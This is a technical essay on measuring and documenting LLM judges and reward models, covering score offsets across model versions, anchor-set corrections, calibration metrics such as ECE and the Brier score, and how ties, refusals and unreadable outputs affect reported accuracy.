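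## The score scale and the grader's version

A judge can pass every swap test and rank answers exactly as people do, yet still give wrong scores. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, give the example of an experienced paralegal who rates five AI-written case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more means usable without edits. A judge rates the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The order is identical and the correlation is 1, but the paralegal would accept three of the summaries and the judge would accept none.

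The two differ in severity, which is how harshly or leniently a grader uses its scale compared with human raters. The simplest measure is the average difference:

offset = average of (grader's score − human score)

In the example, the offset is −4. A constant offset does no harm if one grader scores several answers and the user only wants the best one. If there is a pass mark, the offset changes which answers pass. An average score is wrong by the full offset. If a grader becomes harsher between January and June, an unchanged chatbot will seem to have become worse.

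A grader's offset can also differ between tasks, just as a reward model's zero point can differ between prompts. Its scores can therefore be misleading about which tasks an AI system does well, even if it ranks outputs perfectly within each task.

### Severity in essay scoring

Exam researchers have long measured severity in human examiners. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, applied their methods to 12 LLM judges. The main data were 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, scored on five skills worth 200 points each. The study also used 1,400 English school essays, each scored by two trained raters. Each judge scored every essay three times, except that one judge became unavailable before the English part. The study took about 110,000 calls and cost about $460.

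Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, which means fixing the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. The author controls the files that record this, so readers have to take the record's date partly on trust.

The judges' correlations with the human scores on the ENEM essays were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their severity varied widely. On average, Llama 3.3 70B (correlation 0.50) scored the essays 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.53) scored them 189 points below, a gap of 219 points out of 1,000. Llama 4 Maverick had the same correlation as Sonnet 4.6, but their average scores were 149 points apart.

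The human ENEM scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and the dataset does not record who gave them, so the distance between any judge and "the human standard" is uncertain. This does not affect the gap between two judges, because the human scores cancel out. On the English essays, the two trained raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the highest and lowest judges' averages differed by 15% to 33%. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with two raters exaggerates the contrast, but the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters by standard deviation.

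Averaging repeated calls to the same judge, like averaging several raters, makes the scores more repeatable but does not correct a consistent offset. With the ENEM study's overall figures, averaging three calls instead of using one raises reliability from 0.89 to 0.96 and reduces the typical random error from about 43 points to 25, but Sonnet 4.6's offset of 189 points stays the same.

Severity can also depend on essay quality. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the ENEM essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this is a statistical artefact, because an essay is more likely to be in the top fifth if its human rater was generous. To check, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one rater's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other rater's. The pattern remained in two of the four essay sets, disappeared in one and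 reversed in the last. Where it holds, adding the same number of points to every score will not correct it.

The study also compared five pairs of older and newer models:

| Version change | Offset from human scores | Shift | Correlation | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 to −56 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 to −189 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
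| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 to −147 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 to −23 | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | +30 to −40 | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

Sunkavalli calculated the shifts before rounding, and the largest was 13% of the scale. A user who monitored only the correlation would have seen a slight improvement. Sunkavalli had predicted that kappa would also stay flat, but it moved in four of the five pairs. Users can therefore tell from a change in kappa that something has happened, but not whether scores went up or down.

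### Acceptance rates for workplace tasks

Lyu and Thompson examined how a judge's severity affects an economic finding, the share of AI answers to workplace tasks that are good enough to use. They took 45,796 ratings from an existing survey of US workers, who reported experience in the relevant occupation. They compared 33 judge configurations, which combined different models, prompts and training, on 4,501 of these ratings.

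Workers accepted 61.1% of the responses, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 3.0% of them, and Llama 3.3 70B, which gave almost everything an 8, accepted 97.9%. Each response had only one worker's rating, so nobody can tell which rating was right for a particular response. But random errors by workers would largely cancel out in the average, and they can't explain why the judges differed so much from one another.

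How well a judge ranked responses was a poor guide to how harshly it scored them. Opus 4.7 and a fine-tuned Qwen model were almost equally good at telling which of two responses a worker had rated higher (59.5% and 59.6%), yet their average scores were 4.4 points apart. Lyu and Thompson simulated choosing a judge on half of the tasks and using it on the other half. When they chose by ranking accuracy, the judge's acceptance share was off by 10.5 percentage points on average, compared with 5.8 when they chose by acceptance share.

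A grader can match the workers' average score and still give the wrong pass rate. GPT-OSS-120B's average was within 0.12 points of the workers', but its scores clustered near the pass mark of 7 and it accepted 78.4% of responses. A control that gave every response the average training rating of 6.92 also had an average close to the workers', but it accepted nothing because 6.92 is below the pass mark.

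The study ends with a reporting standard for evaluations that aggregate judges' scores. It has six items:

1. Decision level: say what the scores will be used to assess, such as single responses, occupations or whole systems, before choosing the judge.
2. Ordering, with ties and coverage: report accuracy with ties counted as half, accuracy on the pairs the judge did order, and the share of pairs it ordered. Llama 3.3 70B was right on 63.1% of the pairs it ordered, but it ordered only 5.1% of them, so its accuracy with ties was 50.7%. If the judge sees several responses at once, vary their order and report the effect.
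3. Score level and distribution: report the offset with its uncertainty, the spread of scores relative to people's, the full distribution, and the share that passes at several different pass marks.
4. Simple controls: compare the judge with predictors that use no LLM. A statistical model trained on the workers' ratings, which saw only the words in each response, ordered 64.3% of pairs correctly. The best judge managed 65.8%.
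5. Uncertainty and reliability: calculate uncertainty for the unit that matters, since ratings within one task are not independent, and report how reliable the human scores are at that level. Splitting each occupation's ratings in half gave averages that barely agreed (a reliability of 0.09), so even an excellent judge would have matched them poorly.
6. Separate data: after trying many configurations, retest the chosen one on unused data, with the expected result written down first.

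The fifth item matters for one result in the same study. When a fine-tuned model scored several responses together, with worked examples, instead of one at a time, its correlation with individual ratings rose from 0.21 to 0.26, but its correlation with occupation averages fell from 0.25 to 0.09. Lyu and Thompson had predicted that the pattern would recur on new tasks and workers, and it did. However, they saw a clear decline only in versions of this one fine-tuned model, and the occupation averages are very noisy.

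The maker of a grader could adopt the third item almost unchanged. But none of the six items covers the judge's version, and an offset is of little use to readers who can't tell which grader it belongs to.

### What identifies a grader

Documentation has to specify the model and its exact version, the provider, the date of the test, the prompt, the rubric with its score range, the sampling settings, and the code that turns the output into a score. Two graders that differ in any of these may give different scores.

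When Sunkavalli paraphrased the English rubric, the judges' order from harshest to most lenient changed considerably (a rank correlation of 0.56), though paraphrasing the Portuguese rubric changed it little (0.89). The score range can also matter. Li and colleagues had six LLM judges and their twelve graduate students score the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Agreement between the two groups' averages was 0.853, 0.805 and 0.840 respectively, on a measure that counts offsets as errors. The differences are modest and the best range varied by task, but a user should not assume that 8 out of 10 means the same as 4 out of 5.

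Sampling temperature had little effect on severity in the essay study, at most 9 points out of 1,000. But it accounted for at least 38% of the variance between repeated scores, so any report of repeatability should state the temperature.

The code that reads a judge's verdict can change the results, but it is easy to overlook. Valid scores for each ENEM skill are multiples of 40, so when a judge gave 100, Sunkavalli's code changed it to 80. Rounding up to 120 instead would have added 200 points to an essay with five such scores. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of judges debate their verdicts and ran into a worse problem. If their code could not read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. Debate seemed to raise accuracy by up to 31.7 percentage points, but the team had not stored the raw outputs and could not tell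 how much of the gain came from replacing these default votes. They recommend reporting the share of outputs that the code could read and what it did with the rest.

### Correcting scores with an anchor set

The remedy for an offset starts with an anchor set, a fixed set of answers that people have scored. The answers should come from the user's own kind of work and range from weak to strong. The user runs the grader on them in its final configuration, stores the scores, and calculates the offset:

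corrected score = grader's score − offset

Subtracting Sonnet 4.6's offset of −189 from a score of 431 gives 620. A linear correction, a + b × score, can also stretch a scale that the grader has compressed.

Sunkavalli tested such corrections in an exploratory analysis after the main study. Without correction, the judges' typical error on essays not used as anchors was 191 points. Subtracting the offset reduced it to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. A linear correction with 100 anchors reduced it to 154. Most of the benefit comes from the first few dozen anchors, and Sunkavalli recommends using 30 to 100. The remaining error is large because the judges also disagree with people about individual essays.

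With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%, judged against the human scores. After an offset correction with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. The correction cut total errors from 57% to 26%, which is still far too many for a grader that decides alone.

The correction should also match the statistic that the user will report. After Lyu and Thompson corrected their judges' average scores, the typical configuration's estimate of the share of responses that workers accepted was still off by 10.7 percentage points. Fitting the probability that a worker would accept a response reduced the error to 0.1 points or less. But a constant prediction that didn't use the judge did equally well, so a correct overall share is not evidence that the individual scores are informative.

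The next step is to re-score the same anchors on a schedule and compare each score with the earlier one, which requires no new human labels. The uncertainty of the average change is the standard deviation of the individual changes divided by the square root of the number of anchors. If the standard deviation is 47 points, the lowest in Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays give an uncertainty of 10.5 points. A shift of 133 points would then be unmistakable, but one of 19 could easily be chance. With 100 essays, the uncertainty falls to 4.7 points, and a shift of 19 is unlikely to be chance. In simulations, a 20-essay monitor detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, while detecting the small Opus change required about 100 essays.

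Frequent checking makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent checks. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated the common practice of repeating such a test after every new anchor score. The test raised an alarm in 67% to 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the stake does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching ten times its starting value is at most 10%. With the threshold adjusted for several simultaneous bets, false alarms fell to about 3%.

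Li's anchors also help a company tell whether a fall in a chatbot's scores comes from the chatbot or the judge, because a change in the chatbot cannot affect the scores of fixed anchors. Detecting a subtle change took many anchors. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, average scores rose by at most 7% of the scale. Li's method detected the change in only 7% of runs with 50 anchors and infrequent checks, but in 83% to 100% of runs with 200 anchors and frequent checks. Sunkavalli's monitor could be smaller partly because it compared each essay's new score with its earlier one when the version was known to have changed.

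When the grader's version changes, the user fits a new correction before combining old and new scores. Without one, a group of students re-scored with Sonnet 4.6 instead of 4.5 would appear to have declined by 133 points. Correcting each version separately with 100 anchors reduced the false decline to 0.1 points on average and kept it within 13 points in 95% of simulations.

### Version changes that a correction cannot repair

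A new version of a grader may change the spread of scores as well as their average. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared older and newer versions of three open models on machine learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5, which contradicts the common assumption that newer judges are harsher. Gemma 4 was harsher than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single offset describes the change. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote specific comments on each.

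Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls on an anchor set before anyone adopts a new version:

| Question | Sign of trouble | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the judge still tell answers apart? | More than half the scores are identical, or sound and flawed answers score almost the same | Do not use the new version |
| Has the order changed? | The two versions agree less on the ranking than either does with itself when run twice | Re-score the old answers, or keep the old version |
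| Have only the levels changed? | More than 10% of answers move across the pass mark | Fit a correction |

They set these thresholds after seeing much of the data, so the three open models are not an independent test. A later trial on the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is better evidence. The anchors showed a correctable shift of 0.45 standard deviations towards harshness, while a larger set of proposals showed a shift of 0.73 in the same direction. A correction fitted to the anchors reduced disagreement about which proposals passed, from 33% to 19%. Users should therefore check a correction on other answers before relying on it.

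### Judges that the provider can change or withdraw

All of this is harder with a hosted judge, which runs on the provider's computers. Some model names point to whichever version is current, so the grader can change while its documentation stays the same. Sunkavalli checked for such changes by re-scoring the same 12 essays at temperature 0 during the study, and found that the provider had cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4 before the English essays were scored.

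A dated version is safer but not permanent. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialized variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. Fine-tuned versions shut down with their base model, so a company that fine-tuned GPT-4o as its own judge will lose that judge too.

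The documentation of a hosted judge should therefore give the dated version, any announced shutdown date, and the date and result of the last anchor check. Its maker should store the anchor answers, the human labels and every version's raw scores, because nobody can produce the old scores after a shutdown. During the notice period, the maker should run the replacement on the same anchors and publish a new offset. If the old version shuts down before then and nobody stored its anchor scores, later users cannot tell how much of a change in results came from the judge.

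Makers who need a grader to stay available for years can use an open model and keep a copy of its weights. Zhang and Yang identified theirs by a hash, a short code that changes if the files change. The documentation should still record the software and numerical precision used to run the model, because Sunkavalli warns that these could change how severely it grades even if the weights don't change.

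## Calibration of a grader's confidence

An anchor set can show that a grader's scores are too high or too low on average, but a user who has to act on one verdict needs to know how likely that verdict is to be right. Many graders can give this probability, called the confidence, but it helps only if it is accurate. A grader is calibrated if about 80% of its verdicts with 80% confidence are right, about 60% of those with 60% confidence are right, and so on.

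### Where the confidence comes from

A reward model does not output its confidence, but one can calculate it from the gap between two rewards with the Bradley-Terry formula. A gap of 2.2, for example, gives a probability of 0.90 that people prefer the higher-scoring answer.

An LLM judge assigns a probability to every token it might write next, so a user can take the probability of the verdict token, such as "A" or "B", as a measure of the judge's confidence. But *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that many commercial providers don't release these probabilities, and that when the judge writes its verdict in a structured format, the verdict token's probability is nearly always above 0.999, which makes it useless for telling verdicts apart. It also reports that in three Qwen3.5 models, a randomly chosen correct verdict had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one only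 32% to 49% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Asking the judge to state its confidence as a percentage is simpler than calculating it from token probabilities. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared the two methods and found that stated probabilities differed from the observed accuracy by 0.12 on average, and token probabilities by 0.27.

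Stated percentages tend to be too high, and RLHF may be one reason. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked language models to rate their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 10, and the ratings clustered near the top of the scale after RLHF. They also added random confidence ratings to the answers in RewardBench. The reward models clearly preferred an answer with a rating of 7 to 10 to the identical answer with a rating of 0 to 3, even when the answer was bad. A language model trained against such a reward model can learn to sound confident, and developers may later use it as a judge.

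Another method is to run the judge several times, for example ten, and use the share of runs that agree as the confidence. Ten runs take ten times as much compute, and the method can't detect a mistake that the judge makes every time, such as always picking the first answer.

If the judge's weights are available, a developer can also train a probe, a small statistical model that uses the judge's internal activations to predict whether the verdict is right.

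The documentation has to state what probability the grader's confidence represents. For a maths problem, it is normally the probability that the chosen answer is correct. For a matter of taste, it could be the share of people who would choose the same answer. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains judges to match this share. If seven of ten annotators prefer answer B, the judge should give B a probability of 0.7. A judge that gives B 0.99 agrees with the majority but is badly calibrated.

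### Reliability diagrams, ECE and the Brier score

To check calibration, evaluators group verdicts with similar confidence into bins and calculate the fraction in each bin that are correct. A reliability diagram plots each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. The points for a calibrated grader lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

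The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = sum over all bins of (share of verdicts in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a grader gives 100 verdicts with a confidence of 0.9, of which 75 are right, and 100 with a confidence of 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, and each bin holds half the verdicts:

ECE = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075

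A user might conclude that the grader is somewhat overconfident when it is surest. But suppose the verdicts at 0.9 came from two domains:

| Domain | Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy (95% interval) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 90% (79% to 96%) | 0 |
| Maths | 0.9 | 50 | 30 | 60% (46% to 72%) | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.9 | 100 | 75 | 75% (66% to 82%) | 0.15 |

When the grader reports 0.9 confidence, it is right 90% of the time on chat but only 60% of the time on maths. The combined figure suggests that the grader is overconfident by 15 points, but the table doesn't show a gap of that size for either category. If 80% of the tutoring company's high-confidence verdicts concern maths, the company should expect only about 66% of those high-confidence verdicts overall to be right.

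ECE can also make a useless confidence look perfect. The grader in the example is right on 135 of its 200 verdicts. If it had given every verdict a confidence of 0.675, its ECE would be zero, although nobody could use that number to tell a safe verdict from a risky one. The Brier score does not have this problem:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, and lower scores are better. Here are the scores for three versions of the grader:

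| Confidence given to the two groups | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.225 |
| 0.675 for everything | 0 | 0.219 |
| 0.75 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.214 |

The last version scores best because it is calibrated and also separates more reliable verdicts from less reliable ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends measures derived from scores of this kind over ECE. The Brier score is harder to interpret on its own because it also rises when the questions get harder, so a maker should publish both.

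ECE is also biased upward in small samples, because chance alone produces gaps. If a perfectly calibrated grader gives 100 verdicts at 0.6, the observed accuracy will miss 60% by about 4 points on average. With 10 verdicts, it will miss by about 12 points. A maker who splits a small test into many bins can therefore report a large ECE for a well-calibrated grader, and two makers who use different bins can report different values for the same grader.

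Calibration tests on preference data need to correct for answer order. Datasets usually list the preferred answer first, so if a tester bins pairs by the predicted probability that the first answer is better, it will be the preferred answer 100% of the time in every bin. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of reward models, therefore counts each pair twice, once in each order. With that correction, reward models built on two small Qwen3 models had an expected calibration error below 0.1 on RewardBench. Those built on the smaller model gave many probabilities near 0.5 and were slightly overconfident when they gave higher ones.

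### Easy tests hide overconfidence

In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) measured several kinds of confidence on four test sets. The table shows the ECE for one of their judges, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned for judging. PPE Correctness contains answers that are objectively right or wrong, and PPE Preference contains people's choices between chatbot answers.

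| Test set | Stated confidence | Agreement over ten runs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 0.213 | 0.260 | 0.069 |
| PPE Preference | 0.188 | 0.311 | 0.066 |
| JudgeBench | 0.263 | 0.259 | 0.135 |
| RewardBench | 0.007 | 0.078 | 0.190 |

The judge's stated confidence is almost perfectly calibrated on RewardBench, where the probe does worst, but the probe does best by a wide margin on the other three sets. Radharapu and colleagues attribute the reversal to RewardBench being easier. A judge that gives 95% confidence to everything has an ECE of zero on a test where it is right 95% of the time, and 0.30 on a test where it is right 65% of the time. The probe is more cautious, which raises its ECE on easy questions.

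The probe had an advantage on the two PPE sets because it learned from other examples in them. JudgeBench is the fairer comparison, and the probe still had about half the error of the other methods there. An ECE is hard to interpret without the grader's accuracy on the same test, because overconfidence barely shows when accuracy is very high.

### Reward models on RewardBench 2

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested the calibration of reward models on the four-answer prompts of RewardBench 2. They left out the Ties domain and two models whose scores do not fit the method.

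To get probabilities from four rewards, they used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two answers:

P(answer i is best) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) + exp(r_3) + exp(r_4))

Rewards of 2.1, 1.0, 0.5 and −0.3, for example, give probabilities of about 0.62, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.06. The formula in the paper's appendix omits the exponentials and divides each reward by the sum of the four. Raw rewards can be negative, so this works only if r stands for the exponential of the reward, which is how the paper treats scores elsewhere. Anyone repeating the test should check whether r is the reward or its exponential, since the two give different probabilities.

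The rewards' arbitrary zero point doesn't affect these probabilities, but their scale does. Doubling all four rewards raises the top probability from 0.62 to 0.86 without changing the ranking. Two reward models can therefore rank every answer identically and still have very different calibration.

Thies and colleagues then pooled the predictions for all four positions, sorted them into ten bins of equal width, and compared the average probability in each bin with the share of answers that were right. Without Ties, the benchmark has 1,763 prompts, which makes 7,052 predictions. Three quarters of these concern wrong answers, which affects the result. Suppose a model always gives its favourite 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, and its favourite is right 70% of the time. The ECE is 0.27 if only the favourites are counted but 0.135 if all four positions are, so the two kinds of figure aren't comparable.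 A model that gave every answer 0.25 would have an ECE of zero, even though it expressed no preference among them.

The best-calibrated reward models also tended to be accurate. The ranking by expected calibration error (ECE) was closer to the overall leaderboard than to the ranking in any single domain, though it didn't match the leaderboard exactly. Some link is expected, because when an overconfident model makes fewer mistakes, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy shrinks.

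The link was strongest for the Focus and Safety domains and weakest for Math and Precise Instruction Following. Thies and colleagues suggest that answers can be more or less safe or on topic, so a model's confidence can follow their quality gradually, whereas one small slip makes a solution wrong or breaks an exact instruction. A simpler possible explanation is the number of prompts. Focus and Safety supply 54% of the prompts in the pooled ECE, while Math and Precise Instruction Following supply 19%, so a model that does well on Focus and Safety will have a good pooled ECE almost regardless of how it does in maths. Separate ECEs for each domain would help decide between the explanations. Until a model's maker publishes them, someone who needs a maths grader has little reason to infer good calibration from high overall accuracy.

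### Training a reward model to give probabilities

Some developers build probabilities into the reward model. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each answer a probability distribution over the ratings 1 to 9. It takes the probabilities that a language model assigns to the tokens "1" to "9" and rescales them to add up to 1. Training raises the probability that the preferred answer's rating is higher than the rejected answer's. The final score is the average rating, weighted by probability.

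Only the order of the ratings matters in this training, so a 7 doesn't necessarily mean a good answer. The researchers therefore labeled some of the data for absolute quality and trained the model to rate bad answers 1 to 3, normal ones 4 to 6 and good ones 7 to 9. To measure calibration on RewardBench, they grouped the ratings into the same three tiers and compared them with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified.

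| Model (32 billion parameters) | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 without the new training | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| With training on ratings | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| With training on ratings and tier labels | 90.9% | 5.2% |

The study credits the tier labels with preventing overconfidence, but its figures could also mean that the final model was just as confident as the original and more often right. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, average confidence was about 96% for both models. Users would still benefit from the higher accuracy, but they would see the overconfidence return on harder questions.

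The accuracies in the table seem to refer to tiers. When picking the better of two RewardBench answers, the model scored 91.3% without tier labels and 88.9% with them, so the labels improved the measured calibration but not the choice between answers. The test also favours the last model, which learned the same three tiers that the researchers used to measure it. RewardBench is a weak test of calibration because it is easy and its questions have leaked into training data. The study leaves RewardBench out of one overall average for that reason.

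### Correcting the confidence afterwards

A user can often make a grader's confidence more accurate without retraining the grader. The user labels some verdicts as right or wrong and fits a formula that converts the grader's confidence into the observed accuracy.

The simplest such formula is temperature scaling. It converts the confidence p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), divides by a number T, and converts back:

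corrected log-odds = (original log-odds) / T

Setting T = 2 lowers a confidence of 0.9 to 0.75, which matches the accuracy of those verdicts in the worked example. But it also lowers 0.6 to 0.55, and those verdicts were right 60% of the time, so the grader becomes slightly underconfident on them.

Platt scaling has two adjustable numbers:

corrected log-odds = a × (original log-odds) + b

Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds of the grader's confidence by a and adds b. With a = 0.39 and b = 0.25, it turns a confidence of 0.9 into 0.75 and leaves 0.6 unchanged. It can also take a raw reward in place of the log-odds. When the input is the difference between two answers' rewards, b should be zero, because swapping the answers must turn a 0.7 probability that the first is better into 0.3. Platt scaling is then the same as temperature scaling.

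Isotonic regression replaces each level of confidence with the accuracy observed there, while keeping the corrected values from falling as the original confidence rises. If verdicts at 0.8 confidence are right less often than verdicts at 0.7, it merges the two groups and assigns both their combined accuracy. Because it does not assume a particular formula for the correction, it can fix irregular errors that Platt scaling misses, but it needs more labels to avoid overfitting to noise in the sample.

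Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope a don't change how verdicts rank by confidence. If a grader's wrong verdicts are as confident as its right ones, the corrected confidence scores still won't distinguish them.

### Why one correction fails across prompts

After the Platt correction, the grader in the example has an ECE of zero. Its high-confidence verdicts now have a confidence of 0.75, but they are still right 90% of the time for chat and 60% for maths. The confidence was accurate for chat before the correction. It is now 15 points too low for chat and 15 points too high for maths, and these errors cancel out in the combined result.

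A reward model's zero point can also differ between prompts, so no single curve for converting individual rewards to probabilities can be right for all of them. *InfAlign* (2024) used a reward model to score 100 answers to each of ten prompts and found that the relation between an answer's score and its rank among the 100 differed from prompt to prompt. The paper calls this miscalibration, though it concerns ranks and not the chance of being right.

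Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested how a correction fitted in one domain works in another. Eight small open models judged answers in eight domains, including maths, code and summaries, and stated the probability that each answer was correct. Combining each judge with every ordered pair of different domains gives 448 cases.

| Correction | Labels used to fit it | Average Brier score | Cases made worse |
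|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.414 | |
| Platt scaling | 24 from another domain | 0.362 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | 24 from another domain | 0.336 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from another domain | 0.267 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the same domain | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the same domain | 0.243 | 9% |

Sixteen labels from the right domain helped more than 24 from the wrong one. Temperature scaling probably did best because it fits only one number, while the more flexible methods easily overfit with so few labels. About a fifth of the Platt corrections were nearly flat, giving almost every verdict the same confidence.

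Even the best correction in the table barely beat a judge that always answers 0.5, which would have a Brier score of 0.25. The original confidences were much worse than that, and the corrections mostly stopped the judges from being confidently wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the one leading commercial model in the study, scored 0.232 before correction. Platt scaling with labels from another domain worsened its score by 0.052 on average, while using 16 labels from the same domain improved it by the same amount. A stronger judge has more to lose from a correction fitted to another domain, although one model is weak evidence for a general rule.

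A user cannot tell from a grader's accuracy in two domains whether a correction will carry over, as Afrin and Shihab show with a simple case. Suppose a grader gives half the answers a probability of 0.25 and the other half 0.75. In one domain, 25% of the first half and 75% of the second half are correct, and in another domain these percentages are reversed. Half of all the answers are correct in each domain, but the grader is perfectly calibrated in the first and has a calibration error of 0.5 in the second. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration in a new domain from unlabelled cases alone without assumptions about how the domains are related.

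Users therefore need some labels of their own. The tutoring company could reuse the 100 pairs that its teachers judged to check the grader's accuracy. It should fit the temperature on half of them and measure the result on the other half, since a correction looks better on the labels used to fit it. It also has to reset any confidence cut-offs, because a correction can change how many answers meet them. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, a Platt correction reduced the share of answers with a confidence of at least 0.5 from 74% to 37%.

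### What the documentation should report

The entry on calibration should begin with how the confidence was obtained, in enough detail for a user to reproduce it. "Confidence: 0.9" could be a token probability, a percentage stated by the judge, or the same verdict in nine of ten runs, and the judge in Radharapu and colleagues' tests had a different expected calibration error (ECE) with each method. For a stated percentage, the entry should include the exact prompt and how unreadable replies were handled. Up to 21% of one judge's replies in Afrin and Shihab's study contained no usable number, and their code recorded these as 0.5, which a user could mistake for real uncertainty. For repeated runs, the entry should include the number of runs and the temperature.

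The maker should name the test set, give the grader's accuracy on it, and include at least one test that is hard for the grader. If the published confidence has been corrected, the maker should give the correction formula, its fitted numbers and the data used to fit them, and should measure calibration on different data.

The most useful part is a table with one row for each bin in each domain, giving the average confidence, the number of verdicts and the number that were right. From this table, a user can calculate the ECE, and can also draw the reliability diagram, merge bins that are too small and reweight the domains to match their own work, which a single ECE doesn't allow. The maker can add the Brier score for each domain, next to the score from always guessing the domain's average accuracy, so readers can see whether the confidence carries any information.

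Each accuracy figure needs a confidence interval, which will often be wide. To estimate a bin's accuracy to within 5 percentage points, a maker needs about 140 verdicts if the grader is right 90% of the time and about 370 if it is right 60% of the time. Ten bins in each of six domains would require well over 10,000 labelled verdicts. Most makers will have to settle for three or four bins per domain, which is still enough to reveal a gap as large as the one for maths in the worked example.

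*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes a stricter form of the same idea, a "probability contract" between the team that maintains a grader and the teams that use it. The maintainers might promise an ECE of at most 0.05 on English customer-support messages, and the contract states how often they will check this and what happens if the grader fails. The limit to a named kind of text is essential because nobody could test the same promise for all uses.

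## Abstention, ties and escalation to people

If a grader's confidence is informative, a user can accept only its high-confidence verdicts. The accepted verdicts are then more reliable, but the remaining cases have no verdict. Graders can also fail to produce a verdict for other reasons, and how a report counts all these cases can change the reported accuracy by many percentage points.

### Cases without a preference

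| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Tie | The judge's verdict is that the two answers are equally good |
| Abstention | The judge declines to choose, or a rule rejects its choice because the confidence is too low |
| Refusal | The model or its provider's safety filter declines to process the material |
| Unreadable output | The judge replies, but the software can't find a verdict in the reply |
| Escalation | A person or a stronger grader takes over the case |

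Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs of answers, and people prefer one answer in every pair. The judge picks the preferred answer in 700 pairs and the other answer in 100. It declares a tie in 100, abstains on 50, refuses to judge 20 and gives an unreadable reply for 30.

| Counting rule | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Drop every pair without a preference | 700/800 | 87.5% |
| Count ties as half right and drop the other cases | 750/900 | 83.3% |
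| Let people decide the 100 pairs without a verdict, and count ties as wrong | 800/1,000 | 80.0% |
| Count everything except a right choice as wrong | 700/1,000 | 70.0% |

The 80% describes the judge and the people together, so a maker shouldn't present it as the judge's accuracy.

The rule for counting unreadable verdicts can change which system ranks first. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about medicines. The software could not read the judges' verdicts on 47% to 50% of answers from the system's "graph" mode and 30% to 35% of answers from its "linear" mode. Graph ranked first when the researchers dropped unreadable verdicts, and linear ranked first when they counted them as failures. With this many verdicts missing, neither ranking is reliable.

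Refusals need their own count. *JudgeSense* (2026) tests whether a judge gives the same verdict when the prompt is reworded. If refusals counted as verdicts, a judge that refused everything would score as perfectly consistent. The benchmark therefore leaves refusals out of the consistency score and reports how often a judge refused under one wording but not the other. It also compares judges on the items that all of them answered.

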